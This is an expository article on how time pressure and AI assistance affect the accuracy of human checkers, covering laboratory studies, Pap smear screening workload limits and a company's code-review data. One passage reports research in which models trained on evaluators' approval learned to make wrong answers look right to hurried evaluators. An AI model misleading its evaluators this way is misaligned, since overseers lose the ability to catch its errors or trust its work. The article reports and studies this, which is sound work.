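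A good experiment would randomly select whole teams to receive AI, because norms and targets usually apply to teams. Some of these teams would keep their old output targets, while managers could change the others' targets as usual. If checking time per item fell only in the teams whose targets could change, formal targets would be the likely cause. If it fell in both groups, the cause would more likely be norms, self-imposed pace or greater trust in AI. The experiment should run for at least a year, since managers may not raise targets until the next annual review.

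Researchers would need to log how long people spend checking each item and how many items they finish. They would also need to insert known errors, with safeguards to prevent harm, and count how many the checkers miss. Each group would need about 350 inserted errors to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 30% to 40%, and more if people in the same team check in similar ways.

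A hospital could start with a smaller study, recording how long clinicians keep an AI-drafted note open before signing it. With patients' consent, other clinicians could then compare a random sample of the notes with recordings of the visits. The hospital could repeat the study after some clinics add appointments and others don't, to see whether busier clinicians read the notes faster and miss more mistakes.

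## What less time does to a checker's accuracy

To measure a miss rate, researchers have to know where the errors are. Nobody knows this in an office, but in a laboratory researchers can plant the errors and set how long each person may look. They have done this with faces, luggage, medical images and logic puzzles. People usually make more mistakes when they have less time, but the size of the increase varies widely by task.

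### Accuracy, reliance and missed errors

Suppose an AI labels 100 items and gets 95 right. A checker who corrects four of the five errors and leaves the correct labels alone raises accuracy to 99%. A hurried checker who corrects only two raises it to 97%. Accuracy is only two percentage points lower with the hurried checker, but the miss rate is three times as high, at 60% instead of 20%.

Reliance, meaning how far people follow the machine's answer, can change separately from both. People who rely more on a machine that is more accurate than they are will become more accurate overall, but they will also accept more of its errors. Researchers therefore have to look separately at the items the machine gets wrong.

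### Hurried checks without AI advice

Passport officers compare faces with photographs while a queue builds up. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016) imitated this time pressure by asking 40 students to decide whether each of 200 pairs of faces showed the same person. The students had an average of 10, 8, 6, 4 or 2 seconds per pair. An on-screen gauge showed whether they were on schedule, so they could take longer over a hard pair and catch up later.

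Half the students had time targets that got tighter during the session. They were worse at telling people apart with targets of two and four seconds than with eight, although even the slowest of them averaged only four seconds when allowed ten. A visible clock may therefore reduce accuracy before time runs out, but these students may also have been tired by the time they reached the tighter targets. The other half started with the tightest target, and their accuracy was clearly lower only at two seconds.

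In a pilot study, *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues, 2015), five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 similar ones twice as fast. They had 6 major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed. Since a radiologist at double speed also reads twice as many scans per hour, major misses per hour would rise more than fivefold.

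Five radiologists are too few to show how large the effect is. Muroff and Berlin, in Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, criticise this kind of research for drawing general conclusions from few readers and images. Records from practice also differ from the experimental results. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* says radiologists had spent an average of 25.8 minutes each on 27 CT reports with discrepancies and 25.0 minutes each on comparable reports without them. But difficult scans take longer and probably produce more errors, which could hide any harm from hurrying. Sokolovskaya and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning scans to each speed at random.

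### Advice under a deadline

Some experiments also gave checkers advice from a machine. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with five or ten seconds per bag. In half the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether the bag held a weapon.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After each pair disappeared, participants said whether the faces matched, saw the answer from a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and could then change their answers.

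In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with help from an AI's estimate. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, used logic puzzles in which people chose medicines for sick aliens. In their second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with one that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. The AI suggested the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one the remaining 20%. A second-best choice earned half a point.

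| Task | Time per item | Accuracy | Reliance on advice | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luggage screening | 10 s → 5 s | 90.4% → 83.7% correct, with and without the aid combined | No sign of a rise | Not reported separately |
| Face matching | 10 s → 2 s | 79.8% → 77.6% correct | Answer changed on 14.8% → 17.7% of pairs | Cut accuracy by 31% → 44% (difference not significant) |
| Tumour-cell estimates | No limit → 10 s | Off by 11.7 → 12.2 percentage points (not significant) | 0.48 → 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Overturned a correct estimate in 7% → 7% of cases |
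| Alien puzzles, advice shown first | No timer → 60 s timer | Score of 0.77 → 0.74 | Not reported separately | Accepted 41% → 59% of wrong or second-best advice |

Good AI advice made up for some of the accuracy people lost when they had less time. Before they saw the system's verdict, Hua and colleagues' participants were right about 68% of the time with ten seconds and 63% with two. After they saw it, the gap was only about two points. Advice made up for more of the loss in the alien puzzles, where the timer lowered the scores of people without AI from 0.66 to 0.51. The luggage aid did not make up for the loss. People were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it, so they had little to gain from relying on it more.

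This partly supports the optimists, but it also partly supports those who would end routine human checks. Even with ten seconds, Hua and colleagues' participants still scored more than 12 points below the system alone, because they overruled it when it was right and followed it when it was wrong. If all mistakes were equally serious, an employer would get better results on that task without the checker.

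The rises in reliance were small. On Rosbach and colleagues' scale, a score of 0.5 means an expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% settled on 30%. A rise from 0.48 to 0.54 moves that answer from 29.6% to 30.8%. In the face experiment, part of the rise occurred because people's first answers were worse and so disagreed more often with a system that was usually right. People were also more likely to switch to the system's answer when they were unsure. When the system was wrong, they switched on 33% of the pairs where they had only guessed, but on 6.7% of those where they had felt sure.

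It is less clear that hurried people accept more of a machine's errors. In the face experiment, wrong advice reduced the number of correct answers by a net 44 for every 100 correct first answers at the two-second limit, 45 at five seconds and 31 at ten. The difference was not significant, but each participant saw only two system errors at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Rosbach and colleagues found that wrong advice overturned a correct estimate equally often with and without the countdown, 19 times in 280 in each condition. In those cases, the final estimates were off by 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. With so few cases and such wide variation between them, chance could also explain that gap.

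In an earlier analysis of the same data, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) found no significant overall effect of time pressure on accuracy. When the experts worked without AI, however, their average error rose under time pressure from 13.6 to 15.3 points, an increase that was barely significant when tested on its own.

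Swaroop and colleagues found the clearest increase, from 41% to 59%, but their measure counts second-best medicines as well as wrong ones. Someone short of time could sensibly accept a second-best medicine for half a point and move on, so part of the increase may come from reasonable choices rather than missed errors.

### Why the loss is steep on some tasks and flat on others

Accuracy climbs quickly as a person takes in the most useful evidence, then levels off once further looking adds little. Someone who has to choose between two answers without looking is right half the time by luck. Hua and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were right about 60% of the time after seeing two faces for 0.2 seconds, and nearly 90% after two seconds, about the same as with no limit. Cutting the time from a minute to ten seconds would barely reduce accuracy on such a task, but cutting it from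 two seconds to 0.2 removes three-quarters of the accuracy above chance. Bindemann and colleagues note that people in such experiments could keep thinking after the faces had vanished, so accuracy may actually level off somewhat later.

The more material there is to search, the longer accuracy keeps improving with time. Radiologists may be able to read a plain X-ray quickly with little loss of accuracy, but faster reading usually reduces accuracy on a CT scan made up of many images, according to *Computed tomographic colonography*, a paper on scans of the colon. Checking most office documents is probably more like reading a CT scan. A reader can spot the wrong letterhead at a glance, but has to compare two distant pages to see that their figures conflict.

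People also search faster when they have less time. Rieger and colleagues' participants used a mouse to move a small window across an image of each bag, which recorded how much they uncovered. They uncovered 14.7% of the image per second when they had five seconds and 11.3% when they had ten. They found about 84% of the weapons in five seconds and 94% in ten. Lijo's search formula, fitted to the ten-second result, predicts only 76% at five seconds because it assumes that people search at a constant rate. Lucky guesses may account for some of the difference, but hurrying does seem to reduce accuracy less than the formula predicts.

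Most of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image, and the faster participants, who had five seconds, found 4.8 percentage points fewer of those hidden elsewhere. For participants with ten seconds, the weapon's location made no difference. A code reviewer under time pressure might similarly catch familiar bugs in the usual places and miss a new kind of mistake, which matters if AI makes errors that people don't expect.

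Accuracy can also stay the same when people have less time because they can't recognise the error however long they look. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People are right only about 55% of the time on this task, which is close to guessing, so having less time can't lower their accuracy much.

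If a manager halves the time for checks and sees no drop in accuracy, the checkers might not have needed the extra time, or they might already have been missing most of the errors. Planting some known errors would show which it is.

### Errors in fluent text

A doctor checking an AI-drafted letter has to notice false or missing statements in prose that reads well. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians answered 18 patient messages using AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained planted errors, either factual mistakes or potentially harmful omissions.

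*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that between 13 and 15 of 20 physicians (65–75%) failed to deal adequately with errors in AI-drafted patient messages. They sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Even so, 75% considered the drafts safe and 80% said the drafts reduced mental effort.

Biro and colleagues did not compare different time limits, so the physicians might have missed as many errors even with an hour for each message. The physicians may also have read less carefully than they would for real patients. But the result is a reason not to assume that checking works well until targets rise.

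Fixing a bad draft takes time too. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and doctors. If a doctor has a fixed number of messages to answer, each draft that needs rewriting leaves less time to check the others.

Training can also make errors harder to find. Many AI models are trained partly on people's ratings or comparisons of answers, which makes the models more likely to give the kinds of answer people prefer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects the people who check the answers. They gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem.

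After training on evaluators' approval, the models were no better at these tasks but were better at convincing the evaluators. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. Nobody had intended the models to mislead. A wrong answer that looks right to a hurried evaluator earns the same reward as a correct one, so training can favour either.

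Wen and colleagues kept the time limit the same and changed the model. Their result shows that a checking time that was once long enough can become too short even if the employer never raises a target. In Lijo's formula, k, the average time to find an error, had grown. Because the time limit stayed the same, the result doesn't show how much a longer check would have helped. The models of 2024 were much weaker than current ones, and developers have changed their training methods since, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

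### Why extra time may not cure automation bias

Haduong and Smith's experiment with hotel reviews is a useful test of extra time because some participants chose to slow down. Participants first judged alone whether each review was real or fake, then saw the AI's opinion and gave a final answer. Normally they earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer, but in one condition they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one. Participants in that condition spent 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the AI's opinion, but their accuracy barely changed.

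In another condition, participants got the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They used only 20 seconds on average, and their accuracy fell slightly. Those who had also read a chatbot's explanation of the AI's opinion became clearly worse at both following good advice and rejecting bad advice. One participant reported simply going along with the AI when under the time limit.

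When checkers see the AI's advice may matter as much as how long they have to check it. Some of Swaroop and colleagues' participants had to solve each puzzle themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation. Under a timer, they accepted 44% of its wrong or second-best advice and took 55 seconds per puzzle, while participants who saw the advice first accepted 59% and took 41 seconds. Without a timer, participants who saw the advice first accepted 41% and took 76 seconds. Answering first therefore reduced acceptance of bad advice nearly as much as removing the timer did, and added 14 seconds per puzzle instead of 35.

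Answering first would be harder for a 20-page report, since writing a version would use up the time that AI was supposed to save. A checker could still note the expected total or the main risks before opening the draft. Swaroop and colleagues also found that not everyone benefits. On hard puzzles under time pressure, answering first raised accuracy from 55% to 70% among people who tended to over-rely on the AI, but it mostly just slowed the others down.

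How people use their time also depends on what they know about the machine. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with the help of an imperfect AI system. Those who looked more closely at the information behind its recommendations picked more suitable applicants, although careful people might have chosen better anyway. Telling participants that the system could make errors led them to check more, but reminding them that they were responsible for the decision did not. This is a problem for employers who rely on a signature to make someone read carefully.

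### From an hour in the laboratory to months at work

Most of these experiments took each participant an hour or less, which leaves little time for habits to form, but Swaroop and colleagues saw signs of a habit forming. In their first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with the timer on in every other block. People who had worked under the timer stayed fast after it was gone. They may just have become better at the puzzles. But if they had learned to rush, giving workers their time back might not restore the way they used to check.

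Repetition also biased the students in Bindemann and colleagues' study. Over 200 pairs of faces, they became more likely to say that two faces belonged to the same person, whether their targets were getting tighter or looser. At a border, wrongly matching two faces lets an impostor through. Many checkers approve far more than 200 items in a month.

Errors are also much more common in laboratory experiments than in most jobs. Half of the bags in the luggage experiment contained a weapon, and 4 of the 18 drafts in the patient-message study contained a planted error. A checker who finds nothing for days may stop looking closely, so the miss rate at work could be higher than in any of these experiments.

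Practice might reduce these losses in accuracy. The weavers at Lowell needed more than a year to get used to a third loom, while the novices who searched luggage had less than an hour of practice. Workers can also often decide which items deserve more time, whereas most of the experiments set a time limit for each item. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists have a pile of specimens to get through rather than a ten-second countdown.

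Evidence about whole working days is thin. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, a review, cites research in which radiologists made significantly more errors when they read more than 20 CT scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis a day. It also reports a survey of 35 radiologists in the south of France, 80% of whom read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift. Sokolovskaya has called for larger studies with ordinary caseloads and long periods of fast reading. Studies of cancer screening come closer to those conditions than laboratory studies do, and they include a workload trial with people who examine Pap smears for a living.

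## Computer-assisted cancer screening and the doubled workload limit

Since 2003, laboratories in the United States have used computers to help people check Pap smears for signs of cervical cancer. Federal rules limit how many slides each person may check in a day, and regulators doubled that limit for slides the computer had scanned first. Researchers then tested the effects of a rising pace in real laboratories, over weeks rather than an hour.

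### How a screener reads a Pap smear

A clinician collects cells from the cervix, and a laboratory puts them on a glass slide and stains them. A screener, or cytotechnologist, searches the slide under a microscope for cells that could be or become cancerous. A slide may hold 5,000 to 100,000 cells, and only a few of them may be abnormal. Abnormal findings range from borderline cells, which often turn out to be harmless, through low-grade changes to high-grade ones, which are more likely to become cancer. A pathologist examines any slide the screener finds abnormal. If the screener finds nothing, often nobody else looks, so a missed abnormality can go untreated until the patient's next test.

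In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on women harmed by Pap smears that laboratories had wrongly called normal. Screeners at some of those laboratories were examining 200 or more slides a day by hand, according to *Determining Workload with GYN Cytology Automated Screening Devices* (Birdsong, 2012). Congress responded with a law the next year, and the resulting rules set a maximum of 100 slides a day. Birdsong notes that regulators had no robust data to base the number on. *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), attributes the limit to expert opinion.

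Supervisors must also set a limit for each screener based on that person's performance and reassess it every six months. Under the rule, which Roberson (2012) reproduces, laboratories may not use the maximum as a performance target.

### How 100 slides became 200

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep Imaging System, which scans each slide and picks the 22 small areas, called fields of view, that are most likely to contain abnormal cells. It chooses them by the size of the cell nucleus, how darkly the nucleus stains and how much of the cell it fills. The screener looks at all 22 fields and, if they look normal, can report the slide as negative without examining the rest. If any field looks abnormal, the screener must examine the whole slide, which is called a full manual review.

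The FDA set the limit for this system at 200 slides a day, including time for manual reviews, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. The FDA relied on a trial in which eight screeners at four institutions read about 9,950 slides by hand and later with the imager. With the imager, they typically doubled their daily output and caught more abnormal slides overall, but the trial showed no significant improvement for low-grade or high-grade changes.

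Much of that output was hypothetical. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) point out in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging* that the highest daily figures were scaled up from shorter days. The fastest screener averaged 230 slides per eight hours but screened for only 4.2 hours a day, and so examined about 121 slides. The trial's top figure of 320 was one screener's best hourly rate multiplied by eight. At the one site where people screened for nearly eight hours a day, they averaged 109 slides, far below 200, though the sites may have differed in other ways.

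The FDA approved a similar device, the FocalPoint GS, in 2008. It picks 10 fields per slide, and its workload limit was 170 slides. The screeners whose workloads the manufacturer reported all averaged five hours a day or less.

Scaling up from a short workday to a full one assumes that people work as fast and as accurately in the eighth hour as in the first. *Imaging systems, workload limits, and screening accuracy* (Lane, 2011) describes a study that followed four screeners for eight months. Two of them worked faster in the afternoon than in the morning and found significantly fewer abnormal slides.

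### Fifty-three seconds per slide

The American Society of Cytopathology set up a task force in 2009 to work out a safe limit. Its chair, the pathologist Tarik Elsheikh, calculated how long a screener working at the maximum pace could look at each slide. Eight hours divided by 200 slides is 144 seconds per slide. Elsheikh estimated that handling and aligning a slide takes 48 seconds, and that checking the patient's records and entering the result takes 43 seconds. Together these tasks take 91 seconds, which leaves 53 seconds to look at the 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field.

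| Slides in eight hours | Total time per slide | Time left for the fields | Time per field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 288 seconds | 197 seconds | 9.0 seconds |
| 150 | 192 seconds | 101 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| 200 | 144 seconds | 53 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

This is the time budget c = H/n − m, with m fixed at 91 seconds. Because handling and records take as long per slide as before, doubling the number of slides cuts the viewing time per slide by 73%, not by half. The calculation also assumes no breaks. With seven hours of screening, 200 slides would leave 35 seconds to view each slide, or 1.6 seconds per field.

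If clerks handled the 43 seconds of record-keeping, a screener at the maximum pace would have 96 seconds to examine the fields. The manufacturers' trials left out most of this record-keeping, which is one reason their screeners looked so fast.

Few laboratories seem to have worked at 200 slides a day. In a survey of 31 laboratories with 312 screeners, the hospital laboratories all averaged 100 or fewer, and 88% of the others averaged 120 or fewer. But hardly any large commercial laboratories took part, and they may have had the most to gain from a faster pace.

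### Three screeners speed up

Elsheikh and colleagues studied how fast people could screen with the ThinPrep imager before their accuracy suffered. They followed three screeners with between 2.5 and 18.5 years of experience at a laboratory in Indianapolis for eight weeks. The screeners examined 9,667 slides in all. They had no other duties and did not have to recheck patients' records, which usually took about a minute per slide.

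For three weeks the screeners worked at their usual speed. For the next three they worked as fast as they felt was safe. In the last two weeks the researchers asked each of them to aim for about 15% more than that, stressing that this was an expectation and not a quota. Colleagues outside the study rescreened every slide.

| | Usual pace | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
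| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full manual review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal, as published | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Missed cases found by rescreening | 11 | 21 |

In interviews afterwards, the screeners described how they had kept up. They had set themselves a quota that nobody required, and two of them used a timer. They stopped glancing beyond the edges of the 22 fields, as their laboratory encouraged them to do. They also ignored subtle signs that would normally have led them to examine the whole slide, and stopped showing difficult cases to colleagues because it took too long. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They felt guilty about thinking about the patients less, and believed they could not work at this pace routinely.

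These accounts match the measured fall in manual reviews, which is too large to attribute to chance. They also show how an expectation can work like a quota. Similarly, workers at the technology company the Berkeley researchers studied came to treat their colleagues' speed as normal.

### Rechecking the headline result

The effect on accuracy is less certain than the paper suggests. Its main result is that the share of slides reported as abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, with a P value below .001, meaning that a difference at least this large would have less than a 0.1% chance of occurring if the pace had no effect. But the 8.3% doesn't match the paper's own counts.

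The three screeners examined 3,107 slides in the fastest phase. The paper's summary lists 300 abnormal findings, which would be 9.7% of those slides, but its counts for the individual screeners add up to 267, or 8.6%. The published rate would be right if the 300 findings came from about 3,600 slides rather than 3,107.

It is unclear which count is correct. The lower one matches the percentages published for each screener, but the paper also lists 176 borderline, 68 low-grade and 24 high-grade findings, which already add up to 268.

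With 267 findings, the abnormal rate fell by about 17%, and a standard test gives a P value of about .02, so the fall is probably real. With 300, the rate fell by only 7%, and the P value is about .33, so chance could easily explain the fall. Neither count gives a P value below .001.

The number of missed cases is closer to what patients care about. Rescreening found 11 misses at the usual pace (3.8% of abnormal findings) and 21 at the fastest pace (7.0%). The rate nearly doubled, but the P value is .08, above the usual cutoff of .05. Dividing by 267 findings instead of 300 raises the rate at the fastest pace to 7.9% and lowers the P value to about .04, so whether the difference is statistically significant also depends on which count is right.

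Elsheikh and colleagues got a P value below .01 by tripling the number of misses, because an earlier study had estimated that rescreening catches only 30% of them. The true number may well have been about three times as high, but multiplying the counts adds no observations, so it can't strengthen the evidence.

Laboratories test borderline samples for high-risk human papillomavirus (HPV), the cause of most cervical cancers. As screeners worked faster, the share of these samples that tested positive rose from 47.6% to 58.6%, which Elsheikh and colleagues take as a sign that hurried screeners overlooked subtle changes. By the paper's counts, however, screeners found HPV-positive borderline cases on 3.2% of slides at their usual pace and 3.3% at the fastest. Nearly all of the fall in borderline findings was in cases without the virus, which are less dangerous. Screeners also found 24 high-grade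 cases at each pace, or 0.9% of slides at the usual pace and 0.8% at the fastest.

The study had only three screeners and no comparison group working at a constant pace, so it could not separate the effects of speed from those of growing fatigue or a change in the mix of patients. The screeners had only a few weeks to adapt, and they knew that colleagues would recheck every slide, which may have made them less careful. The study is good evidence that people under pressure check less thoroughly, but weaker evidence about how many dangerous cases they miss as a result.

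### A second imager and a middle range

Levi and colleagues repeated the design with three other screeners and the FocalPoint imager, and Elsheikh's presentation for the task force gives the results. Over six weeks, the screeners' workload rose from 76.7 to 114.1 slides a day, and the time they spent on each slide's fields fell from 5.5 minutes to 3.7. They gave 19% of slides a full manual review, down from 38%. The share of slides they reported as abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%, and the rate of missed cases rose from 1% to 6.9% (P < .001 for both).

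This makes it more likely that the losses in the first study were real. But Elsheikh was a co-author of both studies, so the second is not an independent check. The slides also give the rise in missed cases as 60%, but a rise from 1% to 6.9% is nearly sevenfold, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

Elsheikh (2015) summarises a review of studies that compared the ThinPrep imager with reading slides by hand. Below 60 slides a day, workload made no difference to accuracy. Between 60 and 103, screeners consistently found more high-grade changes with the imager than without it, but this advantage disappeared above 103.

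This supports both those who are optimistic about computer assistance and those who fear it will lead to excessive workloads. The machine saved time, and screeners who used only part of that time to examine more slides caught more disease. The benefit disappeared when they worked faster. The exact workload limits are less reliable, because the review compared different laboratories, and those with heavy workloads may also have differed in training or in their patients.

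### What regulators changed

In 2010 the FDA changed how laboratories count slides. It had learned that laboratories were interpreting the limits differently and that supervisors were failing to set individual limits. Under the new method, a slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the fields, as one if the screener reviews the whole slide by hand, and as one and a half if the screener does both. The total may not exceed 100. The FDA also made manufacturers revise their labels and notify customers, according to Faison (2012).

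If a share f of slides needs a full manual review after the screener has looked at the fields, the most slides a person can examine in a day is

100 / (0.5 + f)

The daily maximum is still 200 slides with no manual reviews, but it falls to 143 when 20% of slides are reviewed manually. The recount therefore lowered the limit for most screeners but still allowed the pace that had worn out the three screeners in Indianapolis. Their usual pace comes to about 66 counted slides a day and their fastest to about 83, both within the limit.

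A drawback of the method is that a screener under pressure to produce more can stay within the limit by skipping full manual reviews. A screener who gives a full manual review to 10% of slides instead of 20% may examine 167 a day instead of 143. The screeners in both studies sped up by skipping these reviews.

In 2011 the task force addressed this by recommending that laboratories average no more than 70 counted slides per screener per day, which is 100 actual slides if 20% get a full manual review. It also recommended that screeners fully review at least 15% of slides or twice the share found to be abnormal, whichever is higher, and screen for no more than seven hours a day. Most of the main professional societies endorsed this advice. The evidence for it came largely from Elsheikh and another member of the task force, Andrew Renshaw, so the endorsements aren't independent confirmation.

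The federal maximum stayed at 100. In 2012 officials asked CLIAC (2012), a committee that advised the government on laboratory rules, how to tell whether the limit was appropriate and what lowering it might do. Gill (2012) told the committee in *Automated Cytology Workload* that almost any lower limit would be an improvement but would not be enough by itself.

Four years later, Gutierrez presented data on how long 102 screeners took over their slides and proposed a personal limit for each screener. The imager's software would use that person's performance over the previous two to four weeks to set how much each type of review counted toward the limit. A faster screener's slides would presumably count for less, so that person could review more of them. This resembles Weitzman's ratchet, although the proposal would have kept the value of each type of review within a set range. The proposal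 also relied on speed, which doesn't measure how many abnormal cells a screener misses.

The government disbanded the committee on March 31, 2025 (CLIAC, 2025). States can set stricter rules. The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026), a document of proposed revisions, lists a requirement to reassess screeners every three months during their first year with a semi-automated device. A form from the same department limits counted slides to 80, with no exceptions.

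### Genius, the newer AI system

In 2024 the FDA cleared Genius, an AI system from Hologic, which also makes the ThinPrep imager. Genius photographs the whole slide, and a neural network selects cells for the screener to examine on a computer screen. According to the FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, the screen shows 30 main images, with up to 30 more available. The screener can also view any other part of the slide on the screen, and must examine the glass slide if still unsure. A case reviewed on Genius counts as half a slide, so the daily maximum is again 200 cases.

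In Hologic's main trial, 12 teams of a screener and a pathologist at four laboratories examined 1,994 slides by hand, with the older imager and with Genius. An expert panel decided the correct diagnoses. The teams correctly graded 74.0% of high-grade or cancerous cases by hand, 77.9% with the older imager and 81.5% with Genius. They also gave more false alarms with Genius. The gain over manual reading differed greatly between laboratories, as figures from Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) show:

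| Laboratory | Correctly graded by hand | Correctly graded with Genius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 87.4% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 54.4% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 86.7% |

Almost the whole average gain comes from laboratory 3, which did unusually badly by hand. Without it, the combined figures are 80.1% by hand and 80.7% with Genius. The teams at laboratory 2, which did best by hand, did worse with Genius. Most of these errors were less serious than they sound, because patients whose high-grade changes are graded too low will usually still have follow-up tests. By either method, the teams called only 3% of high-grade cases normal.

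Hologic also timed the 12 screeners and found almost no relationship between speed and accuracy. The fastest had a median of 46 seconds per case and caught 92.3% of abnormal slides, while the slowest took 148 seconds and caught 98.0% but gave many more false alarms. Like Amazon's finding that its faster workers had fewer injuries, this comparison between people doesn't show what happens when the same people have to speed up. The screeners worked on the trial only part time, so it did not test their accuracy over a full day of 200 cases. More than a third of the slides were abnormal, so the trial also did not reproduce the long runs of normal slides in routine work.

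In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025) timed reviews of 1,500 routine cases at a large laboratory in Dallas. Screeners averaged 65 seconds per case with Genius, compared with 133 with the older imager. With Genius, the reviewers agreed with the laboratory's original diagnosis more often on abnormal cases, though not significantly, and less often on normal ones. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, so these results don't show which system led to more errors.

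The same laboratory then adopted Genius for routine work. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it used the saved time. The total number of cases stayed about the same, but the average number of screeners on a given day fell from 10.4 to 8.1, and each handled 94.7 cases a day, up from 74.5. Four newer screeners roughly doubled their output, perhaps partly because they were gaining experience. The busiest of them averaged 122.5 cases a day, which count as about 61 slides if none needed a manual review. That is within the task force's advice for the older imagers.

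After the change, the laboratory reported 6.4% of cases as abnormal, up from 4.9%. Weatherhead and colleagues see this as better detection, but they did not compare the findings with biopsies, so some of the increase may be false alarms. Each of these two papers has at least one co-author who works for Hologic.

The workload also rose for the pathologists who check abnormal cases. Their total reviews rose by 37% while fewer of them worked each day, so each pathologist reviewed an average of 47.3 cases a day, up from 24.5. The study did not measure how long they spent on each case.

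On its product page, *Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, Hologic advertises that Genius "increases workload potential with 0.5 slide equivalent review." Laboratories can safely use that potential only if busy screeners don't miss too many abnormal cases, and none of these studies of Genius measured misses over full working days. Lane describes proposals by Renshaw and Elsheikh that would help measure them. Supervisors could mix slides with known abnormalities into routine work and count how many each screener catches. They could also compare each screener's accuracy between mornings and afternoons and across weekdays, and use any drop to set that person's workload limit.

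## Code review when AI writes most of the code

Most software teams already formally reviewed code changes before AI arrived. A programmer proposes a change to shared code by opening a pull request, which colleagues can examine before the change becomes part of the product. A reviewer reads the altered lines, comments and may ask for revisions, and then somebody merges the change. Review catches defects and spreads knowledge of the code within the team.

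Code-hosting software records who approved each change, when they approved it and what comments they wrote. This makes code review the best-measured case of people checking AI output at work. But the records don't show how long anyone spent reading, so researchers have to infer attention from comments, approvals and delays.

### A company that set out to double its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use.

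The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that person started using the tools. They subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same, to remove the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as holidays. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to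 start, and other versions of the calculation give average gains from 14% to 42%.

The order itself had little immediate effect. Once the researchers accounted for AI use, output was only about 10% higher after the announcement than before it. Expecting more output was therefore not enough to double it, although the expectation may have pushed people to start using the tools.

Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The average developer was active on 15.2 days a month, up from 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Pull requests per active day rose from 1.4 to 2.5. Pull request authors may not have worked harder, because AI wrote most of the code, but reviewers had no such help unless they also handed work to AI.

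### Where the extra changes went

The company's total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. This exceeded the growth in output per developer because the number of active developers also rose by about half. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests as before.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Silent approvals, in which a person approves a change without writing anything, stayed at about half of all pull requests. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from 19% to 84%.

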